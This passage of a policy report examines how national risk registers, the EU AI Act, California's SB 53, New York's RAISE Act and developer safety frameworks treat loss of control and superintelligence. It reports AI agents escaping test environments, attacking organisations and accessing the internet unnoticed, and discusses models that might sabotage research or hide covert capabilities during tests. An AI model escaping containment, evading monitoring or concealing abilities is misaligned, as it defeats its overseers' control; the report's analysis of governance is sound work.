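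The guide does mention AI as a chronic risk and as something that makes acute risks worse. It gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. By November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a parliamentary committee of evidence that AI assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Officials can take such evidence into account when they score the cyberattack entries, without a separate entry for AI.

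The same approach works fairly well for autonomous weapons. The register sorts most emergencies by what happens, and it already covers conventional attacks on infrastructure, the British mainland and allies. If a hostile state sent a swarm of drones that chose their own targets, the ambulance service would face much the same casualties as after any other air raid. The drones' autonomy would matter a lot to lawyers and the armed forces, but emergency planners could treat it as a detail of the attack.

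Loss of control is harder to fit in. The closest new entry is probably digital resilience failure, which is grouped with accidents and system failures. In the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike, engineers had to find and repair a fault. An AI system copying itself between data centres might cause the same disruption while also working against the repairs. The cyberattack entries are written with a human opponent in mind, whom the police or intelligence services might deter, arrest or negotiate with. Owners of acute risks must consider how AI affects those risks, but the owners of the cyberattack and outage entries have no obvious reason to consider an AI system acting without human direction.

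### What a place in the register can change

Pandemics have long been in the national assessment, and their history there shows why the choice of scenario matters. Before Covid-19, officials based the worst case on influenza, but they have since widened it to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government has also run its largest ever national pandemic exercise. Defence Online reported funding of around £1 billion for health protection measures under a new pandemic strategy, and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Most of this surely owes more to Covid-19 than to the pandemic entry in the register. Still, the register helped officials apply the lessons, because there was already a scenario to correct and a department responsible for it.

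Including a risk in the national assessment also brings it to the attention of people outside Whitehall. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers that produce risk registers for their own areas. According to the guide, flooding, water and power failures, pandemics, terrorism and severe weather rank high in all of these registers. A few also include digital risks, such as Gloucestershire's, which lists the cybersecurity of local services. The national register is also written for businesses and charities. A hospital manager could read all these documents carefully and still not know that DSIT has a scenario in which AI escapes control, let alone what it would mean for the hospital.

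There is a reasonable case for the present arrangement. The government's stockpiles and response teams are meant for any emergency, whatever the cause. If a runaway AI system cut off the electricity, the plan for a national power outage would apply, so a separate entry might add little. Local forums could not stop a model from escaping a data centre, and they have to deal with other hazards such as floods.

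The government's own statements have since weakened that defence. In October the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to respond to. It said Britain would need new expertise and capabilities to cope. If that is right, plans for an ordinary power cut are not enough, because they are written for a cause that does not keep changing while engineers restore the supply.

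The October warning also fits poorly with the classification of AI as a chronic risk. Gradual loss of control may well be chronic, but an AI agent breaking out of a company's systems is an acute emergency. Something close to this had already happened on a small scale. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. One exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment. All the incidents arose in testing or development, and Narayan said that existing good practice, along with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them.

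In the same statement he announced £115 million, through the Defence Investment Plan, for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. So the government can fund work on a risk without publishing an entry for it in the national register. But it is hard to see why a government would build an emergency response capability for a risk it considers purely chronic. It would be more consistent to keep gradual loss of control in the Chronic Risks Analysis and make sudden escape an acute entry with a scenario, a score and a lead department.

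It isn't obvious which department should be responsible for catastrophic AI risk. The environment department is responsible for floods, but responsibility for AI has been moving between departments. In February, Jarvis could refer MPs to DSIT. By October, the AI minister's announcements were coming through the Cabinet Office, and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was co-publishing his speech. A reorganisation like this can easily leave one department's specialist register without readers or anyone to maintain it. Entries in the national assessment are less exposed because the system depends on each one having an owner.

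The classified assessment could contain a loss-of-control scenario that the public version leaves out, because the register does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas, according to the guide. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model might escape could help someone make it happen. However, the government can name a risk without publishing the details, as it did in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which lists end-to-end encryption among its 26 risks while the analysis of it remains under review. A one-line entry for loss of control would at least show MPs which department to question.

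Ministers' statements have gone much further than these documents. In October, Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). At the end of November, the Prime Minister's Office reported Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). According to The Straits Times, the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A prime minister can act on a danger that has no number in a register, but emergency planners have much less freedom to do so.

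### The United States, Canada and China

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the homeland security secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess threats that could set back or end civilisation worldwide over the next 30 years. It also called for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test that strategy, so on paper it goes well beyond identifying risks. RAND, an American policy institute, carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers six hazards: AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. RAND also considered how AI could worsen some of the others.

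American intelligence agencies approach AI differently, because their annual threat assessment is largely about adversaries. The 2025 edition discussed AI mainly as a technology in which China wants to overtake the United States by 2030, and as a tool for hostile states. The assessment covers drug cartels, terrorists and other criminals first, and then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so it has no obvious section for an AI system that isn't acting on anyone's behalf.

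The defence authorisation act for 2026 directed the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose remit includes artificial general intelligence, and to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The committee must consider the risks of such systems, how the armed forces might adopt them and what rivals might do with them. Its job is broader than a risk owner's, and its aims may conflict, because the same officials must plan both to use the technology and to guard against it.

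Canada, much like Britain, has divided the subject between emergency planners and futurists. Its first *National Risk Profile*, in 2023, focused on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation, listed AI running "wild" among 35 possible disruptions. By this it meant AI spreading faster than society could keep up.

China has described the extreme scenario more plainly than Britain has. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The committee listed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination. A 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The framework is entirely about AI, so it treats AI as a risk of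 its own, but it is guidance largely for AI developers, providers and users, not an emergency plan.

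## What do laws and standards require of AI developers?

The main laws in Europe and the United States that place duties on AI companies for catastrophic risk are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many companies also follow voluntary standards from NIST, the American government's standards institute, and from ISO. A government's risk register places no duties on these companies.

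A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish or report something. A duty to assess requires it to look for a danger, and a duty to reduce risk requires it to act on what it finds. The difference matters because a developer with weak safeguards can meet a duty to disclose by describing them honestly.

| Instrument | Disclose | Assess | Reduce risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model reports and serious incidents, to the regulator | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Required, to a level the developer proposes and the regulator can challenge |
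| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, model reports, some incidents | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own method | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much as in SB 53, with faster incident reports | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | To an auditor, if the company wants a certificate | Risks within a scope the company sets | Controls the company selects and justifies |

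### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Some of its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. Systemic risks arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, could seriously affect health, safety, security, rights or society, and can spread widely as others adopt the models.

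The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

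Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details on how to do this, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that provides them. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, a definition that includes cases well short of a catastrophe. Superintelligence isn't on the list, although the chapter names self-improvement, deception and resistance to changed goals among the possible causes of loss of control. Autonomous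 weapons aren't listed either, and the Act exempts AI used only for military purposes.

For loss of control, a signatory's work goes roughly like this:

1. It writes a framework that sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and sets out the safeguards for each tier.
2. It analyses the risk. It might test whether a model can copy itself or evade monitoring, then build scenarios and estimate their likelihood and severity.
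3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the developer has to hold the model back, or add safeguards and assess it again.
4. It applies safeguards to the model's behaviour and secures the weights against outsiders, its own staff and the model itself.
5. It sends the regulator a report on the model around the time of release, and keeps watching for problems afterwards.
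6. It reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying out its own weights.

The Code also covers who is responsible for risk, which the British AI documents left vague. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The developer must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

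A company that followed all this would do well on the five tests of whether a risk has been addressed. The weakest part is risk tolerance, because the Code sets no numerical limit for loss of control. Each developer proposes its own limit, and the regulator must decide whether to challenge it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had duties since August 2025, but the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

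The Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those fail. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

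By then the Office faced a difficult case. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

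OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

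In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to people familiar with the matter whom Bloomberg interviewed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that these could open that month or slip to January. In public, the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The lack of fines after four months isn't surprising. When the EU began enforcing similar duties on large online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened cases within months, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

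Any case over the summer's incidents will depend on whether the AI Act covers a model before its release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. The Commission replies that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

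The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better. If the duty to assess loss of control began only at release, it would not cover escapes from the laboratory, where the known escapes have happened. But the lawyers' reading is closer to the plain words of the exemption, and a court could well prefer it. The Commission might avoid the question by examining the companies' conduct under the Code, since both signed it and agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents.

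Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will still rely heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

### California's SB 53

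SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is precise. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

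- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The statute therefore covers loss of control, though at a fairly low threshold. An incident with 51 deaths would score 3 out of 5 for deaths on the British register's impact scale. The definition excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and therefore most military uses. A gradual loss of control would also be hard to classify as "a single incident".

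A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and plans for serious incidents. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. For each new frontier model, the developer publishes a report summarising its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

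Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. However, the law defines these incidents narrowly. If an agent broke out of a test and hacked three companies, but hurt nobody and did much less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments limited some incident categories to cases that cause harm. This is a serious omission, because near misses are often the best warning a risk manager gets.

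The law also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees who assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain colleagues, about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and inform directors every quarter. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

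SB 53 offers much less on reducing risk. The California Legislature described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the state can sue if it does not, but the developer decides how much to promise in it. The developer can also weaken the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

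Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and they are limited to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The public has even less information, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

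### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers, again those with more than $500 million in revenue, must publish safety frameworks and follow them. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

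The bill that the legislature first passed would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final terms dropped that prohibition, which was the bill's clearest duty to reduce risk. The remaining duties begin in 2027, so New York has had nothing to enforce so far.

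### Voluntary standards from NIST and ISO

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out where a system might do harm), measure (assess the risk) and manage (treat it). The framework notes that risks can be long-term and improbable. Where catastrophic risks are present, it says "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them.

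But NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation decides for itself when a risk is bad enough to make it stop. NIST also can't penalise anyone who ignores the framework.

NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. It lists 12 risks, including help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, false information, privacy violations and harmful bias, along with many suggested actions. The profile covers only risks for which there is already evidence and excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. In 2024 that exclusion covered superintelligence and most loss-of-control risks, so a company could complete every suggested action without discussing either.

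ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission, has more force because auditors can certify a company against it. The company must set the scope of its AI management system, assess and treat the risks, and consider the possible consequences for individuals, groups and societies. It must also compare its controls with a list in the standard and justify leaving out any listed control. The companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), applies ISO 31000's general method to AI and offers only guidance. It lists a system's level of automation and the maturity of its technology among the sources of risk. Loss of control could come under either, but the standard doesn't require a company to consider it.

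A bank that wants a certificate for its customer-service chatbot might set the chatbot as the scope, accurate answers and privacy as the objectives, and the product's expected life as the period. It would test for wrong answers and leaks, name an owner and keep good records. The auditor could then approve the system without anyone mentioning superintelligence. This is sensible because the bank doesn't build frontier models and could do little to prevent a dangerous one.

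The same flexibility is harder to defend for a frontier developer, which could obtain a certificate for the products it sells while leaving its most dangerous research outside the scope. A customer who sees the certificate learns that the company manages certain risks in an orderly way, but has to read the scope to find out which. SB 53 does little to change this, because it requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks but doesn't specify which standards to use.

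### The bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that sets safety duties for frontier AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

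- **The FRONTIER Act**, a revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent evaluators, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It is therefore a licensing system.
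- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government standards. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with superintelligence. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, these requirements could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement. The regulator could limit the steps that lead to superintelligence without having to decide whether a model was superintelligent.

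Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost immediately. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of the measures would start in July 2028, more than halfway through the three years in which Paul Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover.

Earlier bills have moved slowly. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators also had proposals for an AI "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for a vote.

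The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities that centres on internal controls and independent audits. Duball called the arrangement self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An audit would supply some of the checking that SB 53 lacks, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

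### Are the rules premature?

One objection to such rules is their cost, which falls hardest on small companies. Suppose compliance takes 20 specialists at $400,000 a year each, or $8 million a year. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 1.6 per cent for one with $500 million. At $2 an hour per chip, the 29-day training run described earlier would cost about $14 million, so an extra $8 million a year would be a serious burden for a start-up that could just afford to train such a model. Established companies can absorb the cost, and might even welcome it if it keeps competitors out.

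California and New York address this objection by reserving most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI Act has no such revenue floor for models with systemic risk, so the objection is stronger in Europe, although the Code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply. However, a small company could build a dangerous model, and most of the duties in the California and New York laws would not apply to it. California's legislature conceded this risk in its law's findings and suggested that more legislation may then be necessary.

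Incumbents can also benefit by weakening the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, served Anthropic's business interests, and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A large developer could gain more from helping write a lenient national law than from strict rules that burden its rivals.

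Another objection is that lawmakers are fixing definitions too early. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly because its focus on the largest models could falsely reassure the public when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to any threshold based on computing power, because as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and those models can fall below the threshold.

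A threshold based on a model's capabilities would track danger better, but a developer can calculate computing power before training and can't know the capabilities until later. The European approach is a reasonable compromise, because exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption and the Commission can designate other models. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

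The best argument for going slowly is that nobody has shown that any existing method would control a superintelligent system, so a law that prescribed one today might commit companies to something useless. Disclosure at least lets researchers and officials compare what developers try. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups rejected disclosure as insufficient in a letter to the Senate after the summer's incidents. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

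That letter's two requests require different amounts of knowledge. A detailed standard for controlling superintelligence would be guesswork in 2026. But an auditor doesn't need to know how to control a superintelligence to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported any model escapes and kept an unsafe model off the internet.

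## How do AI developers' own frameworks deal with superintelligence?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its own in September 2023, and by late 2025 twelve companies had a framework of some kind. California now requires large developers to have one.

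The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no threshold for superintelligence, and Anthropic's doesn't use the word. All three do have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A developer whose models improve their own successors could reach superintelligence quickly, perhaps before its safeguards were ready.

### From a capability to a release decision

Biological weapons are the simplest example of how a framework uses the capability thresholds described earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Testers find out how much the model knows and how far it can help.

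For models over the threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It also has controls against theft of the model's weights and pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. Finally, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The officer is also responsible for carrying out the policy, so the risk has an owner, unlike many risks in government registers.

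Automated research is harder to fit into this scheme because the danger comes from how fast a whole company's research is advancing. Testers can question a model about a pathogen, but they can't measure a company's pace by questioning any single model.

### Three triggers for automated AI research

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. For this second criterion, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

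In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. Progress has doubled when a single year brings the gain of two such years, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It is "Critical" if it is capable of "recursively self improving", which OpenAI defines as either being a superhuman research agent or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

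The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds. One is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI. The other is a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

These triggers differ widely. Anthropic's speed test requires a doubling and OpenAI's higher one requires a fivefold increase, while Google DeepMind's "substantially" has no number. A laboratory could far exceed Anthropic's threshold without coming close to OpenAI's. OpenAI's superhuman research agent is the closest any of the three comes to naming superintelligence, and it covers only one kind of work.

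### What the companies promise, and what they can waive

When its threshold is met, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, and to test its models' behaviour systematically. It also plans to become better than outsiders at finding holes in its own safeguards, and to publish the results with at least one external review. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the work on finding holes in October, nearly three months early.

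A more demanding column beside this one in the policy sets out what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have to show at this point: that even a state-backed team could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model has not picked up dangerous goals. Anthropic recommends this standard to the industry but "cannot commit to following [it] unilaterally".

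According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, it has promised to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

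Anthropic's reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, also points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

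OpenAI's framework is stricter at its highest risk level, Critical. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind promises tighter security and a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before a release or large-scale internal use, but says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

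All three developers have made some of their strictest promises depend on their competitors. Each has a fair reason for this, but together these conditions make the promises weakest when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to skip a safeguard.

### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models and the safeguards around them. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. After introducing a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised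 its rating of the risk, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, to "low".

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the change to the cyberattacks its models had carried out during internal tests. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the argument in Anthropic's report supported a rating of "very low" (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic chose a rating one step higher because it had become less sure of the argument.

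That argument starts from the idea of a misaligned computation: one that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, and that could affect what the model does. Anthropic divides the risk from such misalignment into three kinds. For each kind the expected harm is

*p* × *h* × *u*,

where *p* is the chance that the misalignment exists, *h* the harm it would do, and *u* the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. The total risk is the sum over the three kinds. The table shows the main judgements in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

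| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, and present only in particular contexts | Low expected harm | Likely |

Anthropic bases these words on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, tests of the current models and monitoring of how staff use them. They are much more than guesses, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic's other threat models are less formal. But the inputs are still words, and readers can put very different numbers on them. If "very unlikely" means 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the second row gives a 0.4 per cent chance of a misalignment that safeguards fail to stop.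 If they mean 0.1 and 80 per cent, the chance is 0.02 per cent, twenty times lower.

Anthropic also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning or acting without leaving visible traces, and acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence comes mostly from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them during it.

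Mowshowitz makes two strong objections. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total risk can't be lower than that. He also doubts that the monitoring is good enough. By his account, models in the tests that led to the cyberattacks had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when the incidents at OpenAI prompted it to check its records. The table's last column depends on the kind of safeguard that failed here. He still thinks "low" is about right.

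Outsiders have checked some of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a research organisation that assesses the dangers of AI models, examined the section's reasoning. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Because they saw only the report, they could look for flaws in its argument but could not check whether safeguards such as filters were actually switched on.

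In August, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It revised its February verdict on that risk. Anyone who read the February report would have assumed the classifiers were working. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but the mistake is also a reason to treat any risk rating as provisional until somebody has tested the safeguards behind it.

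### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic also lost confidence in its assessment of automated research, but for a different reason. Its tests were saturating, which means models were scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

This was already a problem in February, when Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". Most of its tests of autonomous ability had saturated, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic conceded that month that ruling out its threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August its best remaining task-based tests had saturated too, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still judged that it had not met the threshold,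 but with less confidence.

The measures that still worked gave conflicting results. Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 2, that its staff used heavily. It scored only 1.5 points higher than the released Mythos 5 on a general capability index, a gap Mowshowitz estimates at about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The first result looks like routine progress, but the second looks like a jump and is more relevant to the threshold.

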